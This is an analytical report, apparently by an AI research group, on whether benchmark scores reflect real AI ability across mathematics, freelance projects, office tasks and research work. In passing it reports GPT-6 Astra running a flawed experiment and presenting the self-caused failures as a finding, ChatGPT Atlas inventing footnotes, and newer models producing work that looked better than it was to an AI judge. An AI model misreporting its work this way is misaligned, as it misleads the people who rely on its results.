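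In Tier 4 the difference is reversed, with GPT-5.2 Pro scoring higher on the held-out problems than on the 28 accessible ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". But if the two sets were equally hard, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems are probably easier. The comparison could therefore miss a small leak. A model that could solve three of the accessible problems on its own, and had leaked answers to two more, would still score far lower on them than on the held-out set.

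Testing models from other companies could settle this, since their developers have no special access to either set. If Google's and Anthropic's models also did much better on the held-out problems, that would mean those problems are easier. Epoch AI could then check whether OpenAI's models did better on the accessible problems than expected from the difference in difficulty.

As with any test that uses held-out questions, even a perfect comparison would not detect training on similar problems. OpenAI also has the questions for the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so it could in principle pay people to solve them, though there is no evidence that it did.

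### Corrected answers and a rival's model

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections happened to test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised a wrong answer from the old solutions would now lose the point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Some corrections changed the question as well as the answer, so the test is imperfect, but widespread memorisation should still have lowered at least some scores.

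The same newsletter has stronger evidence that a very high score doesn't require access to the private problems. Anthropic had no such access, yet its Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. But Anthropic may have trained the model on many problems of the same kind.

The errors had also made earlier models look worse than they were. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version of Tiers 1 to 3. If it got no credit for any of the faulty problems, it solved about 86% of the sound ones. The true figure must be lower, since it would still have got credit for some faulty problems, but part of the jump from 50% to 87% came from the corrections. In November 2025, Epoch AI had also raised the limit on how much text a model could use per problem tenfold, after models increasingly reached the old limit. A trend line through all the published scores would reflect these changes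 as well as real progress.

Progress was still very fast. Epoch AI put the best score at 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by that September, according to *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 98% on Tier 4.

Mathematicians have to prove their results, however, so a correct number is not enough. GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems written by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone. Its solutions were valid, but Pantone noted that both used numerical shortcuts that the problems were not meant to allow. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that contained much of the work needed. Numerical experiments and literature searches are legitimate parts of research, but a model can use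 them to score well without being able to show that its answer must be right.

### Problems that mathematicians had failed to solve

Reasoning tests usually consisted of written questions that an expert could answer in a few hours and whose answers were easy to mark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this format obsolete because models now do too well on such questions. One alternative is to set questions that no expert can answer.

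For the Open Problems benchmark described on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they and others have tried and failed to solve. They rate how important a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", and guess how long the best-placed person would need for an even chance of solving the problem. Their guesses ranged from about a week to ten years. Because no answer is known, each problem needs a program, called a verifier, that can recognise a solution.

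The Hadamard matrix of order 668 shows how this is possible. The task is to fill a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. Finding such a grid is far harder because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill it in. Mathematicians had failed to find one that works.

The benchmark started with 14 problems in early 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but they showed little promise on the real problems and sometimes stopped before reaching a solution. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first solution came in March, to a problem by Will Brian that he and a co-author had been unable to solve since 2019. Epoch AI later dropped that problem because it decided the result wasn't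 notable enough.

The solutions of August 2026 were more significant. Epoch AI provisionally lists the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited the solution to three people and Claude. In the same week, a team of mathematicians working with AI found a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, a result already rated a "major advance" in the benchmark. One of the mathematicians thought it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI has since added a "human + AI" label for cases where people directed an AI that was instrumental in the solution.

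Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to anyone, but only OpenAI has bought it. This is less worrying than OpenAI's access to the original benchmark. A developer can use a verifier to check whether an attempt has succeeded, and so could use it as a reward in training, but the verifier doesn't contain a solution, so a model that found the Hadamard matrix this way would still have solved the problem itself.

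### A conjecture about sums

Verifiers work only for problems whose solutions a short program can test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a second benchmark that covers a wider range of problems by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The benchmark contains 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and chosen by Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and no internet access.

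No solution to any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, so a model trained before then could not have learned one. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more.

One of those three, the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, needs only school arithmetic to state. Choose n positive whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two work, because 1, 2, 4 and 8 produce each total from 0 to 15 exactly once. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to how far the largest number can be reduced:

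largest number ≥ c × 2^n

where c is some fixed positive number that works for every n. With powers of two, the largest number is 0.5 × 2^n. Over several decades mathematicians had found sets that brought this down to about 0.22 × 2^n, which is compatible with the conjecture.

GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture. However small c is, some set of numbers has a largest member below c × 2^n. A computer search for better sets could never have shown this, because each new set only lowers the record a little, and the proof had to show that the record can be lowered without limit. The model succeeded in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

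The same model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 3% on Bloom's list. The Erdős problems are much harder, so the difference doesn't measure the gap between benchmark scores and real ability, but it does show that a model with a nearly perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier can leave most of a harder set of problems unsolved. The 3% may understate what the model can do, because it had to translate each proof into Lean within the budget. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

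### The October release

OpenAI had already published solutions to ten problems in August, found by an early internal version of Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each problem had been open for at least a decade, and that one result was the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones can't approximate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, at the prices OpenAI charged for an earlier model. Astra also produced a Lean proof of each result.

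On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried, or about 9%. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that a result took about three hours of computing on average. Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

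The 9% is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. A list with more obscure questions would have given a higher rate, and "progress" includes results short of a full solution. The rate hardly matters for the question of memorisation, though, because even one correct proof of an open problem, let alone the hundreds here, shows that a model can do more than repeat solutions it has seen.

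The models also succeeded on problems that mathematicians cared about. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Binder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might need more searching than reasoning. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people produced over the previous decade.

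The models had certainly studied a great deal of existing mathematics, and many of their proofs probably combine known methods, as most human proofs do. But their ability in mathematics rose along with their scores, despite the concern that targeted training might raise only the scores. Training on problems with known answers produced models that can solve problems with no known answer. The high FrontierMath scores were an early sign of that ability, even if they were a poor measure of its size.

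### How far the evidence reaches

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, points out that open problems don't require the usual inference from test scores to real work, because solving one is work mathematicians already want done. The delay between benchmark and real work was also short. Models first passed 80% on FrontierMath around June 2026, and by August they were solving problems that had been open for decades. Mathematicians have started to use them too. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, though only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

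Other fields may not follow as quickly, because mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of training. A verifier or a Lean check can determine within minutes whether a model has succeeded, at almost no cost and with very few mistakes. When Epoch AI launched Open Problems, it warned that mathematics might turn out to be easy for AI, as chess and Go were, and that success on problems with automatic checks might not extend to the rest of mathematics, such as building new theories. The Lean proofs have since weakened the second warning, because they cover problems that no simple verifier could handle, though someone still has to state the problem precisely before the model can start.

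Solving these problems also has little immediate economic value. One of the October results was a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, in about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps instead of n × log n. Taken literally, this formula would save about a hundredth of a step out of 30 billion when transforming a billion numbers. The result matters because many experts thought n × log n could not be beaten at all. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas.

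There is little sign that a lead in mathematics automatically brings a lead elsewhere. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score on Epoch AI's combined index, 170, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. That gap is small, and work in both fields can be checked automatically. In the controlled experiments, practice at mathematics helped much less with other kinds of task. The mathematical results are almost no evidence either way about work such as managing a project or choosing a research direction, where success may take months to judge.

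## Real work: has the gap grown, shrunk or held?

A mathematician can tell whether a model has done useful work by checking whether it solved the problem. In most other jobs, someone has to compare the model's output with a professional's, or time people working with and without AI, and both are slow and expensive. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2025, and nearly all found that models do worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. To find out whether the gap is changing, researchers have to repeat the same measurement on later models.

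Most of these measurements were made only once, so they show how large the gap was at the time but not whether it has changed. Two tests, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval, have scored successive models on the same professional tasks. OpenAI has also reported twice how often its agents finish research work unaided. METR repeated its trial of programmers, and Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work three times in 2026, but the conditions or tasks changed between rounds.

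### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known comparison is METR's randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

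Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

On METR's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The tasks in the trial took about two hours, so by METR's curve the model had roughly a one-in-three chance of completing one alone. That might be enough to save time for programmers new to a project, but these developers knew their projects intimately and had to check and tidy whatever the AI wrote. People can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down, so surveys of how useful it feels are weak evidence.

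METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). If the returning developers' estimates from the two trials were independent, a change from 19% more time in the first to 18% less in the second would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

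METR puts little weight on the new figures, partly because developers were keeping work out of the trial that they expected AI to speed up, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). If a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, the saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving would be only about 17%.

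Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in the same two hours and records two hours for each, they have worked three times as fast as the records suggest. Both problems probably hide some of AI's benefit, so the second trial is better evidence that AI had become more useful than of the size of the improvement. Between the two trials, the leading horizon on METR's benchmark rose about fivefold. There's no accepted way to convert a time saving into a task length, so the trials can't show whether g, the ratio of benchmark to real ability, rose or fell.

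Even an accurate measure of the time AI saves can overstate the value it adds. In a May 2026 survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what the person, their team or their managers would find valuable). If AI takes ten minutes to build a chart that would have taken a day, the gain in speed is very large, but the gain in value may be small if nobody would have spent a day on that chart.

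METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

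Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. A benchmark horizon that doubles every 131 days would have grown 1.9-fold in that time. The resemblance to the pilot's result may be a coincidence, since the pilot measured people's time and the horizon measures the length of tasks. The pilot had only one task, and no group worked without AI. A computer can also measure a script's running time exactly, so the task resembles those that developers train models on. The pilot is evidence that progress carries over to people doing research with checkable results, but it provides little evidence about other work.

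### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article on the index, reports that professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

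Scale AI reported that the freelancers had earned $143,991 in total and that the best agent at launch, Manus, earned $1,720. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, so it mostly completed cheaper ones.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has results for newer models. The project counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

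| Model | Accepted (%) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Manus, at launch | 2.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, new setup | 6.3 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, new setup | 8.3 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, new setup | 15.8 | 38 |

The best result rose from 6 projects to 38 in about eight months. Allowing for chance, the true acceptance rate was plausibly between 1% and 5% at the start and between 12% and 21% at the end. Even the smallest rise within those ranges, from 5% to 12%, would mean the rate more than doubled.

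The central figures imply that the odds of success on freelance work rose sevenfold in eight months. With β = 1, a benchmark horizon that doubled every 131 days would have raised the odds on tasks of a fixed length about 3.6-fold over the same period. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that AI's performance on freelance work was catching up with the benchmark.

Some of that rise came from better tools, however. For the last three models, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget runs out. Each project could run for up to 24 hours, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because its output costs more. The published results don't include an older model in the new setup, which would have shown how much of the rise came from the tools.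 Customers can use the same tools, so the rise does count as progress in what AI can do, but the comparison with METR's trend is less exact than it looks.

According to 新智元, Fable 5's first published result was 16.1%, from an evaluation that US export controls interrupted after 218 projects. The current result, 15.8%, matches 38 of the full 240 projects.

AI may still cost more than a freelancer, even with a rising acceptance rate. The freelancers earned an average of $600 per project. If every Fable 5 attempt cost the full $150 allowed, each accepted project would cost about $950, because roughly five in six attempts fail. The client would also have to work out which attempts had failed. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit, though, and prices can fall.

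### A gap that opened between two graders

The same projects provide one of the few direct measurements of a growing gap between a score and real ability. Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until the overall success rate it gave four earlier models matched the rate from human judges, then used it on two newer models.

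| Models | Accepted by people (%) | Accepted by the AI judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The judge's results agreed on the earlier models because it had been adjusted to match them, so some error on later models was expected. But it overestimated both later models by a large factor. A forecaster who relied on it would have concluded that AI was improving at freelance work more than twice as fast as it was. The newer models produced work that looked better than it was, although nobody had trained them to score well with this judge. GPT-5.5, for example, delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

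The judge had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to notice this, and models are still poor at operating such software. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly. An automatic score may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but make progress look much faster than it is.

Measuring the gap as a ratio of task lengths doesn't work for these projects. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so there was no length at which success fell to 50%. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly.

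### Tests of office work

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work as good or better in 38.8% of comparisons. By December GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, an almost fourfold increase in the odds of matching or beating the professional. But on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 4 projects and GPT-5.2 completed 6.

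For those two models, the gap between the tests seems to have widened. This is weak evidence, because a difference of two projects could easily be luck. Most of the freelance work also involved files that GDPval hardly covers, such as 3D models and video. The size of the gap is much clearer than its trend. At the end of 2025, one model could match professionals on self-contained office tasks but failed 97.5% of a broad set of freelance projects.

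In *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, on One Useful Thing, the management professor Ethan Mollick expected the next generation of models to beat the experts on average. When GDPval came out, models lost mainly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, and they were improving fast at both. Mollick didn't expect this to replace jobs soon, because a job consists of many tasks. A professor who hands one task to an AI still has to teach and do research.

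Comparisons like these depend on the scale. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, GDPval scores rose 32 points. From Manus to Fable 5, the best freelance result rose only 13 points, but the odds of success rose by a larger factor. AI ability has no natural unit, as Lewis (2026) also argues in *General capability*, so it's safer to ask what has changed in practice. On the freelance projects, a client could have accepted 32 more out of 240.

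By mid-2026, Fable 5 had very different results on several tests of professional work. On a benchmark from the data vendor Mercor, it completed 40.9% of tasks in corporate law, 46.4% in consulting and 47.7% in investment banking, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Agents' Last Exam, from a Berkeley research centre, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix, a news site about universities, reported that no model reached 25% on it and that every leading agent, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tasks.

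The highest of these scores came from Mercor, a company that also sells training tasks to AI developers, which is what one would expect if developers had trained for this kind of test. But Mercor's tasks are mostly documents and spreadsheets, and may be easier than making an animation. If training for office tests were the main source of progress, a new model should pull ahead on those tests and not on freelance work. Yet Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by only 2.3 points in consulting, 46.4% to 44.1%, while it succeeded two and a half times as often on freelance projects. Fable 5's larger budget on the freelance projects explains some of that lead, though perhaps not all.

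### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI's staff have tried to automate their own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published in February, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each:

- Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model with more than 40 settings. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's.
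- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all, Ho would still have preferred to rewrite it from scratch.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied an article from Google Docs into a newsletter, and made up the footnotes.

GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval by then. Ho's explanation is that benchmark makers need to test models quickly and regularly, so they choose clean tasks with clear endings.

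Epoch AI ran a more formal test in October. According to Epoch AI, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It got one attempt per task, with no human help. Graders used checklists of what they would require from a colleague, and a score of 100% meant Epoch AI would be happy to leave the task to the AI.

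*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a main finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but it produced a cluttered chart where the staff designer had made a simple one.

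When Astra was released in September, OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. These scores aren't comparable with the share of a checklist, but the differences among them suggest that the apparent size of the gap depends heavily on which benchmark one chooses.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers another round of tests in November, with the two models in the title and four others. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The index therefore rose noticeably within weeks, while the models tested still fell short of the standard for real work.

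Pass-or-fail grading can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and whether a model meets one doesn't affect whether it meets the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement (%) | Chance of meeting all ten (%) |
|---|---|
| 65 | 1 |
| 80 | 11 |
| 90 | 35 |
| 97 | 74 |

Going from 65% to 80% would barely change how many tasks the AI could take over, while going from 90% to 97% would more than double that number. Employers could therefore see a wide gap for several generations of models and then see it close quickly. But the last requirements may also be the hardest to meet. Hong and colleagues note that a model can suggest promising research directions but struggles to turn them into experiments.

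Epoch AI's choice of tasks also hides some progress. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it had stayed as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, and all tasks had counted equally, the leaders' average would have been 68% instead of 65%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining ones will always be tasks AI fails at, so it would have to keep grading the old tasks as well to follow the gap over time.

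### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has the clearest figures over time for work that people delegated to AI. The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided, among those that would take a person two to four hours, rose from an estimated 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

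These figures allow a rough estimate of g's growth. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold, from 0.30 to 0.85. If β is 1, the time horizon for this work also grew 2.9-fold in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. The change in g also depends on how fast the benchmark horizon grew in the same months, and METR's data give three possible doubling times.

| Benchmark horizon doubles every | Its growth in seven months | Change in g |
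|---|---|---|
| 197 days (trend since 2019) | 2.1-fold | Falls by a quarter |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 3.1-fold | Rises by about 9% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 5.3-fold | Nearly doubles |

The gap stays almost constant at the middle rate but grows quickly at the fastest. Nobody knows which rate applied in 2026, because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the leading models' abilities.

In March, a 23% success rate on tasks of around 2.8 hours implied a horizon of about 50 minutes for the delegated work. METR had estimated a benchmark horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 the month before, so g, the ratio of the two, was about 14, although METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours allows anything from 6 to 78. By October the horizon for the delegated work was about 2.4 hours, and the benchmark horizon would have had to reach about 34 hours for g to stay at 14. Naam's conversion from Epoch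 AI's index gave 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, which corresponds to about 107 hours at 50%. On that estimate, g had tripled.

The estimate for real work is also uncertain. If success falls more gradually with task length on delegated tasks than on METR's benchmark, the same rise in the success rate means a larger rise in the horizon. If β were 0.5, OpenAI's horizon would have grown eightfold and g would probably have fallen.

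OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give the agent. As they learn what it can do, they may stop giving it hopeless tasks, which would raise the success rate without any change in the model. Or they may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would lower the rate. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products speed up research, though a company making up a number to look good would probably have chosen one higher than 46%. If the figures are roughly right, they rule out the possibility that benchmark scores rose in 2026 while performance on this kind of real work stayed the same.

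### Judgement and consistency

Research at OpenAI includes a lot of programming, which developers train models on heavily. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covered work that is harder to check. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

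This result is striking given that AI was proving famous conjectures that same autumn. In a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it.

The judgement tasks can't yet show whether the gap is growing. When no design is useful, models can improve a great deal before their scores rise. Most models on the Remote Labor Index likewise scored between 1% and 3% at first. The ratings of arguments are more promising. METR (2026) used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the scores could reveal a trend if it gives later models the same set. For now, the best evidence that judgement is falling behind is indirect. Epoch AI found that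 progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Models can also fail at work because they are unreliable on easy steps. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

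Employers care about the second figure because a clerk who reads one invoice correctly should also read a slightly different one correctly. Small error rates also add up over a long job. A model that gets each easy step right 97% of the time gets through 20 of them without a mistake only 54% of the time. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so typical office work may contain fewer such traps. They have also tested the models only once. Ordinary benchmarks that count a single try could hide whether the difference in consistency is widening or narrowing.

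### Forecasts of scores and forecasts of work

Some daily users of models doubted the progress early on. *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, a spring 2025 LessWrong post by a founder of a computer security start-up, reported that models released since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored higher on public tests but were not noticeably better at the company's work of finding security flaws. METR's first trial, covering much the same period, shows why impressions alone are unreliable, but the start-up also had its own internal tests.

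Any pause in new models' progress at security work was short. In a test that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. This is real work on real software, though it is a different task from finding unknown flaws. A gap that seems to be widening over a few months can evidently close again.

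Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks. Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. People often cite this record against the idea that benchmarks exaggerate progress.

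Errors in forecasts of benchmark scores can't show whether the gap has grown, shrunk or held. Suppose a forecaster expects the benchmark horizon B to grow fourfold in a year, and it grows eightfold. If the gap g (B divided by real ability R) stayed constant, R also grew eightfold. If g doubled, R grew fourfold, and if g rose eightfold, R didn't grow at all. The forecast error is the same in all three cases. Training for the test could even have caused the error, since a forecaster who expected only ordinary learning would underestimate scores that also rose through preparation.

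Revenue forecasts are more useful, because customers can stop paying for a model that does well only on tests. Todd found that superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. If models had improved on benchmarks but not at anything people wanted, revenue would probably have fallen short of the forecast.

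But revenue doesn't measure ability directly. It can double because twice as many companies buy the same model, or because each customer uses it more. It also depends on accounting, since a company can count a sale through a partner in full or record only its own share. And much of the money may come from programming, where AI has been strongest. Fast revenue growth is therefore evidence against the gap having widened everywhere, but the gap could still have widened in most jobs and narrowed in a few valuable ones.

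Forecasts about specific tasks come closest to measuring R. In February, Ho estimated when an AI would do each of the three tasks well enough for Epoch AI to use the result.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 (%) | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10 | Late 2027 |
| Write a publishable article, with two rounds of feedback | 5 | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Transfer an article to the newsletter and website | 10 | Mid-2028 |

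For the website, Ho started from METR's trend, which pointed to a time horizon of about a day by December, and guessed that the job would take a person several days. Ho had no trend to extend for the article, but expected slower progress there because good writing is hard to score and AI companies earn more from programming.

Epoch AI's November result, on similar but not identical work, fits Ho's forecasts. This is weak evidence so far, because Ho thought success in 2026 was unlikely. Ho's forecast dates in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. If benchmark scores keep beating forecasts but AI has still not done tasks like these by those dates, the gap will have widened.
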